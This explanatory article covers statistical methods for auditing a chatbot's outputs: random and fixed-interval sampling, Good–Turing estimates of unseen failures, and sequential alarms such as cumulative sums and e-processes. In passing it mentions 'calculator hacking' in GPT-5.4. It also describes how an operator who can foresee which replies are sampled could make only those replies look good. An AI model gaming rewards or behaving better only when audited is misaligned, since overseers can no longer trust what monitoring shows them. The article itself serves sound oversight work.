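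An audit of simulated replies also misses failures that the simulation doesn't reproduce. The simulation greatly underestimated the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. If calculator hacking had first appeared in that model, 200,000 simulated replies would have contained three or four examples instead of about 70. The simulation also generates only the next reply in each conversation, so it could easily miss a failure that becomes visible only after several replies.

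### Conversations in which the user's mood worsens

Another way to search without a list is to start from users' reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, January 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI judges to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user becomes more upset or discouraged. The judges then consider whether the model did something wrong that might have caused the change, and group similar problems. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

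A user's later messages can reveal failures that are hard to see in the reply itself. In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and the model wrote code that deleted entire rows. A judge who saw only the code would have had trouble telling that it was wrong, but the user ran it and then complained that all the data had gone.

The judges didn't need to be told which failures to look for. They also detected differences between models that users had already noticed, such as GPT-5 being less colloquial than GPT-4o. This is a useful check, but it tests the method on differences OpenAI already knew about.

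Even if a violation is twice as likely in conversations where mood worsens, most violations occur in other conversations unless worsening mood is very common. Suppose mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and 2% of these contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest (invented figures). Then the conversations with worsening mood contain only 18% of all violations.

The method will mostly miss failures that users like or don't notice. A customer who is wrongly told she has an extra week to return a product may thank the system and leave. If wrong deadlines were twice as common in the 10% of conversations where mood worsened as in the rest, a random sample of 500 from that 10% would have a 97% chance of including one, compared with 87% for a sample of 500 from the whole log. But if customers are usually happy with the wrong deadline, the chance could be lower than 87%.

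Finding a failure sometimes depends on luck. One user asked the model to polish a message begging another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation because the pleading in the draft sounded like the user's own distress. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch", and the judge might well have missed a cheerful message with the same purpose.

### Estimating what remains unseen

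Reviewers can use the failures they have already found to estimate how much they have yet to discover. The *Good–Turing estimate* does this by counting the types of failure that have appeared exactly once. According to *STADS* (2018), which applies the method to software testing, Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War.

Suppose reviewers at another invented company read 4,000 random replies and find 40 failures:

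| Type of failure | Times found |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised refund promise | 18 |
| Wrong deadline | 9 |
| Wrong product | 5 |
| Wrong customer name | 3 |
| Reply in the wrong language | 2 |
| Invented discount code | 1 |
| Cancellation of the wrong order | 1 |
| Another customer's address | 1 |

Three of the 40 failures are of types that appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 3/40, or 7.5%. Dividing three by all 4,000 replies gives the estimated chance that the next reply will contain a failure of a new type, 0.075%. If the company sends 100,000 replies a month, that is about 75 such replies a month.

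Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains why this works. If one failure is removed from the sample and its type doesn't appear among the other 39, it would have been a discovery for someone who had seen only those 39. Repeating this for each of the 40 failures gives exactly three discoveries, because three types appear only once in the sample. The share of discoveries, 3/40, estimates the chance that one more random failure would be of a new type.

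Hsu notes that the estimate is unbiased for a sample with one fewer observation. For the full sample, it is slightly too high on average, because each extra observation can only reduce what remains unseen. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend it to software developers as a cautious guide to whether a product is ready for release.

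The estimate is cautious only on average. In one simulation, with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, it averaged 29.3%, while the true unseen share averaged 27.7%. But it was at least as high as the true share in only 53% of samples, so a developer who relied on a single sample would have underestimated the risk almost half the time. Every draw in the simulation was an encounter with some defect, so the result is better read as a share of encounters than of users.

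The Good–Turing estimate can be badly misleading for the invented company with 400 wrong deadlines. If its 500 readings in a month find three refund promises and no wrong deadlines, no failure type appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. Yet 400 replies in the log have a failure of an unseen type.

*STADS* reports that the method is quite accurate in large samples, but that the guaranteed margin of error is very large in small ones. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds however common or rare the types are. With n random observations, the error is at most 1/n + 2.42√(ln(80)/n) at least 95% of the time. This limit is 23 percentage points for 500 replies and 8 points for 4,000, which is more than 100 times the estimate of 0.075%. The limit covers the worst case, and the usual error is much smaller. Still, the estimate in the example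 depends on three replies. If the reviewers had found one or five single failures instead, which would not be surprising, the estimate would have been 0.025% or 0.125%.

The answer also depends on how finely reviewers divide failures into types. If they split the nine wrong deadlines by product, and two products had one each, five types would have been seen once and the estimate would rise from 7.5% to 12.5% of failures. If they instead grouped the three single failures under "other", the estimate would fall to zero. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) found a similar effect in movement-sensor data in *Blind-Spot Mass*. They measured the share of the data that belonged to situations with fewer than five examples. That share rose as they distinguished situations by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement as well as by activity, and it reached about 95% with the finest division.

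So the company should decide how to divide failures into types before it counts them, and it should count how often each type appears in a random sample. It can't use a list of known bugs, because such a list usually has one entry per bug. Every type would then appear exactly once, and the estimate would be 100%.

Even an accurate Good–Turing estimate doesn't identify the unseen failures or measure how serious they would be. It also leaves out failures that the reviewers read but didn't recognise, because they never counted them.

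### Grave failures that are too rare to sample

Some failures would be unacceptable even if they happened only once in ten million outputs. Reviewers would need to read about 30 million randomly chosen outputs for a 95% chance of seeing one. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, a rate 50 times as high as one in ten million.

The invented company sends only 1.2 million replies a year, so it would have a failure of this kind about once in eight years, and each failure would have a 1 in 200 chance of entering the sample. A service that sent a billion replies a month would have about 100 such failures every month, but even a random sample of 700,000 replies a month would include one in only about 7% of months.

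If those 700,000 readings contained no grave failures, the rule of three would put the upper limit on their rate at about 43 in ten million. At that rate, the larger service would have around 4,300 grave failures a month. So a clean sample of this size shows that grave failures are uncommon, but not that there are none.

AI judges can read far more outputs than people can, but when failures are rare, false alarms become a serious problem. If a judge read 30 million outputs, three of them failures, and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 acceptable outputs, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 false alarms to find the three failures.

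Sampling more heavily from risky conversations, and correcting for it afterwards, could reduce the number of outputs that have to be read, but it requires knowing which conversations are risky. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* adds that this method may still not be enough when a new model has abilities that past conversations rarely call on.

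## Reading every k-th output

The probabilities in the previous section assume that reviewers draw replies at random. A simpler plan is to read every 200th reply. Statisticians call this systematic sampling, and the outputs it selects form a *fixed-interval sample*. In many logs it works about as well as a random draw, but it can fail badly if the log contains a repeating pattern. Reviewers may see no sign of the failure in the replies they read.

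### Setting the interval and the start

The invented company would follow three steps:

1. Divide the number of outputs by the number the reviewers can read. Here 100,000/500 = 200, so the interval k is 200.
2. Draw a random starting number from 1 to 200.
3. Read the output at that position and every 200th output after it. If the starting number is 57, the reviewers read replies 57, 257, 457 and so on up to 99,857.

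This procedure can produce only 200 different samples, one for each start, and every reply belongs to exactly one of them. Reply 457, for example, enters the sample only if the start is 57. Every reply therefore has a 1 in 200 chance of inclusion, and multiplying the number of failures found by 200 gives an unbiased estimate of the total. This holds even if the number of replies isn't a multiple of 200. With 100,130 replies, starts from 1 to 130 give 501 readings and the others give 500.

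This works only if the start is random. If the company always began with the first reply of the month, the sample would consist of replies 1, 201, 401 and so on, and the other 99,500 could never be chosen.

The rule leaves no room for the preferences that distort haphazard selection, and anyone can check that it was followed, since the next reply selected after reply 57 must be reply 257. It also needs no list made in advance. Duffield (2004), in *Sampling for Passive Internet Measurement*, describes how a network device sets a counter to k, counts down by one for each item, takes the item at zero, and resets the counter. However, the workload rises and falls with the traffic, so if the company sent 200,000 replies one month, its reviewers would have 1,000 to read.

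The readings are also spread evenly over the month, which helps catch faults that come in bursts. If all 400 wrong deadlines occurred in one unbroken run, every fixed-interval sample would contain exactly two of them, whereas a random sample would miss them all 13% of the time. If they were scattered at random through the log, both methods would have about an 87% chance of including at least one.

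### When the rule is more precise than a random draw

W. G. and L. H. Madow were the first to study systematic sampling, in 1944, according to Wolter (1983), in *An Investigation of Some Estimators of Variance for Systematic Sampling*. He gives the variance of the estimated average as

Variance = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of readings and σ² is the variance among all outputs in the log, which is p(1 − p) for a failure rate p. The correlation ρ measures how alike two outputs in the same possible sample tend to be. The formula has the same form as the design effect for whole conversations because a fixed-interval sample is in effect a single group of 500 replies.

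When ρ is about zero, the rule is as precise as a simple random sample. But the formula multiplies ρ by 499, so a very small correlation has a large effect. A ρ of 0.002 doubles the variance, while a ρ of −0.002 reduces it almost to zero.

A steady trend makes ρ negative, because each sample contains low, medium and high values. Suppose the length of the company's replies rises evenly from 100 to 200 words during the month, with no other variation. A simple random sample of 500 would estimate the monthly average with a standard error of about 1.3 words, compared with 0.06 words for a fixed-interval sample.

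The gain is much smaller for rare failures. If the failure rate rose steadily from zero to 2% over the month, and individual replies otherwise failed at random, the standard error would be 0.444 percentage points with the fixed interval and 0.445 with a random draw. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from which replies happen to fail, and spreading the readings evenly does not reduce that uncertainty.

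Runs of consecutive failures make a bigger difference. If the 1,000 failures came in ten runs of 100 at unrelated points in the log, the fixed-interval estimate would have a standard error of about 316 failures, compared with 445 for a random draw.

Sorting can help too. Wolter notes that the method reflects any grouping in the list, even one nobody has noticed. If 5% of replies concern cancellations and the company sorts the finished log by topic, a sample of every 200th reply will include exactly 25 about cancellations. A random sample of the same size would include 25 on average, but often 20 or 30.

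Cochran (1946), in *Relative Accuracy of Systematic and Stratified Random Samples for a Certain Class*, studied lists in which nearby items resemble each other and the resemblance fades with distance. Many output logs are probably like this, because replies sent within the same hour share the same software and faults. He compared sampling at a fixed interval with simple random sampling and with dividing the list into blocks and picking one item at random from each.

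The block design was always at least as accurate on average as the simple random sample, but the fixed interval was not. In some of these lists, the fixed interval was more accurate than the block design at one sampling rate and less accurate than a simple random sample at another. It was the most accurate design at every sample size if the resemblance between items faded quickly at first and then more slowly as the distance between them grew. A company would have to know a good deal about its log to be sure that it met this condition.

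### A fault in every fiftieth reply

Suppose another company sends customers' questions to 50 servers in strict rotation, and one server has an out-of-date calendar. Every 50th reply then gives a wrong deadline, so a log of 100,000 replies contains 2,000 wrong ones, or 2%.

If the reviewers read every 200th reply, every reply they read comes from the same server, because 200 is a multiple of 50. For 196 of the 200 possible starts, that server works properly and they find no failures. For the other four, all 500 replies they read are failures. The estimate is still unbiased, because it averages 2% over the 200 starts, but in any given month it is either 0% or 100%.

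With an interval of 201, each reading comes from the next server in the rotation, so the reviewers read about ten outputs from each of the 50 servers. They find 9 or 10 failures, for an estimate between 1.8% and 2.0%. Other intervals fall in between, depending on the largest number that divides both the interval and 50.

| Interval | Replies read | Servers visited | Chance of finding no failures | Failure rate in the remaining samples |
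|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 1 | 98% | 100% |
| 210 | 476 or 477 | 5 | 90% | About 20% |
| 205 | 487 or 488 | 10 | 80% | About 10% |
| 201 | 497 or 498 | 50 | 0% | About 2% |

Reading more replies doesn't necessarily help. If the reviewers doubled their work and read every 100th reply, or quadrupled it and read every 50th, they would still see only one server and have a 98% chance of missing the fault. In Wolter's formula, ρ is 1, so 500 readings give no more information than one. The standard error is 14 percentage points, compared with 0.63 for a random sample of 500.

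Drawing a new start each month is better than letting the counter run on, which could keep the reviewers on the same server indefinitely. Even with a new start each month, the reviewers would have a 78% chance of missing the fault for a whole year.

A prime number is a safer interval than a round one. With k = 199, the reviewers would read 502 or 503 replies and visit every position in any cycle shorter than 199. They would still miss most positions in a cycle of exactly 199, or of any multiple of 199 short enough to repeat through the log. The company may not know which cycles its log contains. Zseby (2009) gives a similar warning in *Techniques for IP Packet Selection*, an internet standard for sampling network traffic. Duffield traces cycles in network traffic to timers and scheduled programs, and either could affect a chatbot.

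### Why one start gives no reliable margin of error

The reviewers who happened on a working server would see no failures in 500 replies. The rule of three would give them an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate, less than a third of the true rate. But the rule applies only to independent readings, which these are not. Reviewers with one of the four unlucky starts would also be misled, because the usual formula gives a standard error of zero when every reply in the sample fails or none does.

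Wolter explains that a fixed-interval sample with one random start is a single draw from the possible samples, and one draw gives no information about how much such draws vary. No formula can therefore give an unbiased estimate of the variance, or one that is sure to improve as the sample grows.

Analysts have to use substitute variance estimators that make assumptions about the order of the list. Wolter compared eight of them. In a simulation where the sampling interval equalled the length of a cycle in the list, 95% confidence intervals from the ordinary random-sampling formula contained the true average 14% of the time.

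On real data without such cycles, the ordinary formula did much better. Wolter tested it on survey records of whether people were unemployed, which is a yes-or-no outcome, like whether a reply is a failure. With the records in three different orders, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate in 90%, 96% and 98% of the possible samples. For the sales of fuel-oil dealers listed in order of payroll, the formula gave a variance almost three times too large because it does not account for the benefit of the trend.

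He generally advises learning as much as possible about the list first. If that fails, he favours formulas based on the differences between neighbouring readings, which worked reasonably well on most of his lists. In the 50-server log, though, neighbouring readings are identical, so these formulas would also estimate the error as zero.

### Counting outputs and watching the clock

Instead of counting replies, a company might have its reviewers take the next reply at set times. To sample 500 replies from a 30-day month, they would take one every 86 minutes. Unlike taking every k-th reply, this gives replies sent at quiet times a much higher chance of selection than replies sent at busy times.

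Suppose the company sends 90,000 of its replies by day and 10,000 by night, over equal numbers of hours. Reviewers who select replies by the clock will read 250 from each period, so a night reply has a 1 in 40 chance of being selected and a day reply has a 1 in 360 chance. If 700 of the 1,000 failures occur by day and 300 by night, the failure rate in the sample will average 1.9%, almost twice the true rate of 1%.

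The company could correct this by dividing by the inclusion probabilities, if it knew how many replies it sent in each period. The corrected estimate would still be less precise than one from counting, with a standard error of about 510 failures instead of 445. It would also still be biased within each period, because the next reply after a set time is more likely to be one that follows a long gap. If the system makes mistakes when hundreds of customers write at once, sampling by the clock will tend to miss those mistakes.

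*Application of sampling methodologies to wide-area network traffic characterization* (claffy, Polyzos and Braun, 1993) compared the two approaches using a full record of traffic from a large network. It simulated samples triggered by a clock and by a count of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. The clock-based samples matched the full record less well. Within each approach, it made little difference whether the selection was random or regular. Duffield attributes the clock's poor results to bursts of closely spaced packets, which a clock easily misses.

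The tests measured common properties such as packet size, so they don't show that taking every k-th output is safe for finding rare failures. They do suggest that a company now sampling at fixed time intervals should switch to sampling by count before addressing subtler problems.

Sampling by the clock is the right choice for questions about time, such as what share of the month the system was unavailable. Much of the research on regular and random timing comes from this kind of measurement, in which engineers check the state of a network at chosen moments.

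### Selections that somebody can foresee

*Framework for IP Performance Metrics* (Paxson, 1998), a guide to measuring internet performance, gives two reasons for avoiding fixed intervals. The first is that measurements may synchronise with a cycle in the network. Measuring can even create such a cycle, because regular bursts of test traffic add to congestion and can push the network into a synchronised pattern. Reviewers don't add traffic when they only read a log, so their sampling shouldn't create a cycle. The second reason is that people can predict when a measurement is due and change their behaviour for it.

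The second reason could matter a great deal to a company that hires a contractor to run its chatbot. If the contractor knows the start and the interval, it can have a person write the 500 replies that the reviewers will read and leave the other 99,500 to the machine. The audit would then find almost nothing wrong. A random start gives little protection if the reviewers work during the month, because once they ask about reply 57, the contractor can work out that replies 257 and 457 are next.

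Air pollution monitoring provides evidence of this. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring sites measure fine particles only once every six days, on dates it publishes a year ahead. It chose a regular cycle because random days would have cost more to administer. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used 13 years of satellite data to compare pollution near these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, and the gap exceeded 7% in counties where recent pollution had been close to the legal limit.

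Few things besides the monitoring schedule follow a six-day cycle, so the gap is unlikely to be a coincidence. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared after a monitor shut down. On days when the monitors were running, cities were also 10% more likely to issue warnings asking residents to pollute less.

A later official analysis is less clear. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found about 9% more pollution on unmonitored days near sites that measure every third day, but its results for the six-day schedule were inconclusive. It also found 4% more pollution near sites scheduled to measure every day on days when their monitors were switched off. A published schedule can't explain that difference, so some of the 9% may have another cause, such as local agencies switching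 monitors off when they expect bad air.

The inspectors recommended limiting access to the schedule to state, local and tribal monitoring agencies and their laboratories, and the EPA agreed. This may not be enough, because state and local governments face penalties when an area fails the standard, and Zou's evidence on warnings suggests that some of them take part in the gaming. Anyone who learns one monitored date can also work out the rest of the cycle.

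The inspectors also advised the EPA to screen for suspicious sites using other measurements, such as satellite data, which would work well for an output audit too. The invented company's automatic flag checks every reply and marks 2% of the log. Of the 6,000 replies read in a year, about 120 should therefore be flagged. If only 60 were, somebody would probably be treating the sampled replies differently.

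Predicting which replies will be sampled is a danger only if someone can act on the prediction in time. Reviewers can prevent this by drawing the starting point after the month is over and the company has finalized its log, because nobody can improve a reply that a customer has already received. The only drawback is delay. Reviewers who need to read replies as they go out should choose a less regular design.

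### Four alternatives

Each design below gives every reply a 1 in 200 chance of selection. The standard errors are for the log with one faulty server in 50. The last column assumes that selection happens during the month and that the operator soon learns which replies the reviewers have read.

| Design | Standard error, percentage points | Estimating the error from one sample | Could the operator foresee selections? |
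|---|---|---|---|
| Every 200th reply, one random start | 14 | No unbiased estimate | Yes, after the first |
| One random reply from each block of 200 | 0.63 | Approximate | Partly |
| Separate random choice for each reply | 0.63 | Yes | No |
| Every 2,000th reply from ten random starts | 4.4 | Yes, but rough | Yes, after the first 2,000 replies |
| Hash of the reply's identifier with a secret key | 0.63 | Yes, if the hash behaves randomly | Only with the key |

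The reviewers divide the log into blocks of 200 and draw a random position in each. This is the block design from Cochran's comparison. It prevents the picks from lining up with the servers' cycle while still spreading them over the month. The sample also still includes at least one output from any run of 400 wrong deadlines, because such a run must cover at least one whole block.

Reviewers can't get an exactly unbiased estimate of the error from one pick per block, because a single pick doesn't show how much replies vary within the block. They can compare neighbouring blocks instead, which tends to overstate the error slightly, or draw two replies from each block of 400. If an operator can see each pick as it happens, it also knows that the later replies in that block won't be reviewed. On average, these would make up about half of all replies.

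As each reply goes out, a computer selects it with probability 1/200, regardless of its earlier selections. Paxson calls this geometric sampling and regards it as unbiased and impossible to predict. It also needs no list of replies. The number of replies selected each month varies, usually between about 456 and 544, and a typical month will contain about three gaps of more than 1,000 replies. A run of 400 wrong deadlines would have a 13% chance of being missed entirely, the same as with a simple random sample.

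The equivalent for sampling by time is *Poisson sampling*, in which the waiting times between measurements follow an exponential distribution. The chance that the next measurement comes in the following minute is the same however long the wait has been. Paxson preferred this method for internet measurements in general. Much of its appeal comes from the PASTA theorem ("Poisson arrivals see time averages"), which states that the share of measurements taken while a system is in a given state equals, on average, the share of time the system spends in that state.

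Baccelli, Machiraju and colleagues later considered the benefits of Poisson-based measurement unclear in *The Role of PASTA in Network Measurement*. *A System Theoretic Approach to Bandwidth Estimation* (2008) cites work showing that when the measurements don't disturb the network, Poisson timing isn't justified by default and doesn't give the smallest variance. Either regular or Poisson timing can be more precise, depending on how the measured quantity is correlated over time. *H-Probe* (2012) cites experiments in which the difference was sometimes insignificant. A later standard from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, accepts regular measurement with random start times and a limited duration.

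These criticisms are mainly about precision and don't weaken the case for unpredictable selection where an operator has a reason to cheat. The loss of precision is also tiny for rare failures. In the original example with 1,000 failures, separate random choices give a standard error of about 446 failures, compared with 445 for a simple random sample of fixed size.

**Several random starts.** The reviewers could draw ten random starts between 1 and 2,000 and read every 2,000th reply from each. The differences between the resulting ten samples of 50 would give an unbiased estimate of the error. Wolter warns that using several starts can make the main estimate less precise. The method also gives little protection against cycles. In the 50-server log, all ten starts would miss the faulty server about 82% of the time, and the reviewers would again have 500 clean replies and an estimated error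 of zero.

The company could compute a hash of each reply's identifier and select the reply if the hash, read as a number, fell in the lowest two-hundredth of the possible range. The same identifier always gives the same hash, so hashing selects the same items at different places, which is the main reason Zseby recommends it. If the company recorded replies both when the system wrote them and when the delivery service sent them, the reviewers could select the same 500 or so from both records and check whether anything had changed in between.

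A hash always gives the same output for the same input, so anyone who knows the function and the selected range can work out which replies the reviewers will read. To prevent this, the company has to add a secret key to the input and keep the key from whoever runs the system or assigns the identifiers, because a stronger hash function alone would be just as predictable to them.

The function must be secret, and its outcomes must be hard to predict from earlier ones. Zseby reports that with one simple type of function, an attacker who knows the outcome for about 2/p items, where p is the sampling rate, can begin to produce items that all get the same outcome. At a rate of 1 in 200, the attacker would have to learn whether the reviewers read each of about 400 replies. Cryptographic functions with a secret key resist this attack. In tests that Zseby cites, they were 7 to 10 times slower than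 the alternatives, which matters for a router but not for a company that sends 100,000 replies a month.

The company also has to choose carefully what to hash. If it hashed the customer's account number, the reviewers would get every reply to the selected customers and see the same customers each month until somebody changed the key. If it hashed the text of the reply, identical replies would either all be in the sample or all be left out. If the 400 replies with wrong deadlines were identical, the reviewers would have a 99.5% chance of seeing none of them.

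## Deciding when a run of samples should raise an alarm

Reviewers who read outputs all year have to decide when the results are bad enough to call in an engineer or stop the system. In this section, the invented company's normal failure rate is 1%, and it wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 3%.

### The cost of repeated looking

Suppose the company tests every week whether its failure rate has risen, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the rate never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. The company would average two or three a year, and its engineers may soon stop taking alarms seriously.

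Testing every day is no better, because 500 replies a month is only about 17 a day, too few to provide much information. At a 1% failure rate, 84% of days show no failures, and even at 3%, 60% show none. If the company raised an alarm whenever it found two or more failures in a day, it would on average get a false alarm every 81 days and take 11 days to notice a rise to 3%.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms in a realistic setting. An AI judge regularly re-scored a fixed set of items that people had already labelled. Li tested a method the paper calls standard industry practice, which compares the latest scores with a baseline at the 5% level after every new observation. Among streams in which nothing had changed, this method raised false alarms on 75% in one dataset and 67% in another.

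### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published an early solution in 1943. He designed it for factory production lines, but it works the same way for a stream of replies:

1. Read every output until i outputs in a row are acceptable.
2. Then read only a random fraction f of the outputs.
3. On finding a failure, go back to step 1.

At a failure rate p, a spell of full reading lasts (1 − (1 − p)ⁱ) / (p(1 − p)ⁱ) outputs on average, and the sampling spell that follows lasts 1/(fp). Dividing the outputs that reviewers read in both spells by the outputs that the system produced gives the long-run share inspected:

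Share inspected = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

With i = 100 and f = 1/545, the company would read about 500 replies a month at its normal failure rate, about 3,700 at a 3% failure rate, and about 23,700 at 5%. The growing workload is the plan's only alarm, and a company with enough reviewers for only 500 replies a month couldn't keep up. Even at the normal failure rate, the reviewers would go back to reading every reply about twice a month, because a single failure triggers the switch.

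Dodge's inspectors replaced every defective piece they found. If the company's reviewers could likewise correct the bad replies they found before customers saw them, and failures occurred independently at a steady rate, no more than about 3.8% of the replies sent would be failures in the long run, however high that rate was. This guarantee does not hold if reviewers only read a log after the replies have gone out.

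### Control charts and cumulative sums

Walter Shewhart, also at Bell, introduced the *control chart* in the 1920s. To use one, the company would plot its failure rate each week and raise an alarm if the rate went more than three standard errors above normal. With 115 readings a week and a normal rate of 1%, this limit is 0.01 + 3√(0.01 × 0.99/115), or 3.8%, so five failures would raise an alarm. False alarms would come about once every three years, but the chart would take 27 days on average to detect a rise to 3%.

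The chart is slow to raise an alarm because it treats each week separately. Four failures a week for three weeks would not set it off, even though that is 12 failures in 345 readings, or 3.5%.

A *cumulative sum* keeps a running score instead. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, cites a 1954 paper by E. S. Page as a source of this approach and argues for treating deployed language models as a problem of statistical process control. Each reply changes the score according to how likely that reply is at a 3% failure rate compared with a 1% rate. A failure is three times as likely at 3%, and an acceptable reply is 0.98 times as likely. The score adds the logarithms of these ratios, 1.10 and −0.020, so a failure raises it about 54 times as much as an acceptable reply lowers it. The score never falls below zero, so a long run of acceptable replies can't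 hide a later rise in failures.

The table compares several rules at 500 readings a month, assuming that readings are independent.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Two failures in a day | 81 days | 11 days |
| Five failures in a week | 3.1 years | 27 days |
| Cumulative sum reaches 162 points | 7.5 months | 12 days |
| Cumulative sum reaches 216 points | 2 years | 17 days |
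| Cumulative sum reaches 270 points | 6 years | 22 days |

At 270 points, the cumulative sum raises half as many false alarms as the weekly chart and is five days faster. Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but brings more false alarms. The delay matters because at the higher failure rate about 67 extra failures reach customers every day, or about 1,150 in 17 days.

The company can reduce both false alarms and delay only by reading more outputs. If it doubled its readings to 1,000 a month and kept the threshold at 216, the delay would fall to nine days, but false alarms would come once a year instead of once every two years. If it also raised the threshold to 270, false alarms would come once every three years and the delay would be 11 days, both better than under the original rule.

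### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed his *sequential probability ratio test* during the Second World War to decide between two possibilities with as few observations as possible. It uses the same points as the cumulative sum, but the score can fall below zero and there are two boundaries. Suppose the company accepts a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is 3% when it is 1%, and a 10% chance of the opposite mistake. The boundaries for the score, in logarithms, are:

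- ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89, or about 142 points, where the company concludes that the rate is 3%
- ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25, or about −110 points, where it concludes that the rate is 1%

Wald's test ends after 111 replies if all of them are acceptable. When the true rate of unacceptable replies is 3%, the average score at the end is about 0.9 × 2.89 − 0.1 × 2.25 = 2.38. Each reading adds 0.0132 on average, so the test takes about 180 readings on average. When the rate is 1%, it takes about 216. A sample of fixed size would need about 390 readings for the same error rates. The test is slowest when the true rate is between 1% and 3%, averaging about 290 readings at 1.8%.

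Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, show that a sequential test can be much faster and more reliable when the problem is larger. They used boundaries like Wald's to test whether models that predict income favoured one sex by more than five percentage points. When the gap was 17 points, the test needed about 191 queries on average, compared with 4,000 for the fixed-size audit, and was right in all 20 runs. When the gap was 9 points, it needed 2,349 queries and was right in 75% of runs. For a different measure of fairness with a gap of 7.5 points, 80% of runs were inconclusive.

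The fixed-size audit got that last case right every time, but it was almost certain to, because it read the whole pool of records that the researchers had used to calculate the correct answer. The sequential test also made few outright mistakes, but it usually ran out of records before reaching either boundary.

Page's cumulative sum amounts to repeating Wald's test, starting again whenever the score returns to zero. A single run of the test suits a question with a clear starting point, such as whether a new release is worse than the last one.

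None of these rules is much use for discovering an unanticipated failure. Suppose the wrong deadlines raised the company's failure rate from 0.6% to 1%. With the same error rates as before, Wald's test would need about 2,100 readings on average to detect the higher rate, or over four months. But a reviewer reading random samples would find the first wrong deadline after 250 readings on average, or about 15 days. A reviewer who finds a new kind of failure should report it immediately, whatever the running score.

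### E-processes

Wald's test requires a stopping rule fixed in advance. In practice, a manager may ask for results early, or reviewers may continue sampling because the evidence looks close to the alarm threshold. An *e-process* keeps its false-alarm guarantee in both cases.

The test is easiest to understand as a bet. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is at most 1%. After reading each randomly sampled reply, she multiplies her money by 3 if it is a failure and by 0.98 if it is acceptable. At a failure rate of exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.98, which is 1 apart from rounding, so the bet is fair. At any lower rate, she loses money on average. If her money grows large, the claim is probably false.

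Formally, an e-process for a claim is a sequence of non-negative numbers whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim is true, whatever rule someone uses to decide when to stop, provided the rule depends only on what they have seen so far. *Ville's inequality* then limits the chance of a false alarm:

P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the sceptic decides to stop as soon as she has $20. If the claim is true, she can't have more than $1 on average when she stops, so her chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore check her total after every reading for years and raise an alarm if it reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm.

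If the failure rate is 3% from the start, this bet takes between about 230 and 310 readings on average to reach $20. It takes much longer if the rate rises later. After a normal month with five failures in 500 readings, the sceptic has about one cent left and would need at least 580 more readings on average to reach $20.

The company can reduce this problem by splitting the dollar into 12 equal bets and starting one each month. The total is still an e-process, so the chance of a false alarm during the year is at most 5%. If the rate rises at the start of a month, the bet that begins that month will raise the alarm after about 410 to 500 readings. The cumulative sum with a threshold of 270 points needs 371 readings, but it has about a 15% chance of a false alarm in a year.

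*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to audits of deployed models. A sceptic bets that a model treats two groups differently. Each time she sees one decision from each group, she multiplies her wealth by 1 + λ(difference between the decisions), having set λ before seeing them. With λ = 0.5, her wealth grows by half if the model approves only the applicant from the group she believes it favours, and halves if it approves only the other. She adjusts λ as she learns, so she doesn't have to specify the size of the gap beforehand.

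Betting was compared with an ordinary test that an auditor repeats on each new batch of data, using records on credit, income and health insurance. Without a correction for repetition, the ordinary test's false-alarm rate was far above its target. In the few cases where it was faster than betting, it gave false alarms more than half the time. A correction that required stronger evidence from each successive batch reduced the false alarms, but the corrected test was usually slower than betting.

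The method also works when some records are more likely to be selected than others, as long as the auditor knows the probabilities. In the insurance data, Chugg and colleagues sampled some regions more heavily, which delayed the alarm but kept false alarms within the limit. Detection time is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so a gap half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

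In Li's more recent comparison, on the same streams where the usual test failed, an e-process with a 10% limit on false alarms raised them 3% of the time. It detected a real but small change, caused by a new version of the judge model, in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other. Page–Hinkley, a relative of the cumulative sum, also kept false alarms below 10%, but it detected the change in only 8% and 40% of runs. Unlike the e-process, it also needs extra streams without any change to set its threshold, and the comparison used 60.

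### What else the 2026 papers add

An e-process can raise an alarm very quickly when the difference is large. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests whether a service secretly sends some of its customers' requests to a different model. With 30% of requests diverted, the e-process raised an alarm after about 28 queries on average for a model of another size from the same family, and after about 68 for a different model. When the only change was in how randomly the model chose its words, the e-process detected the change within 200 queries in 1% of runs.

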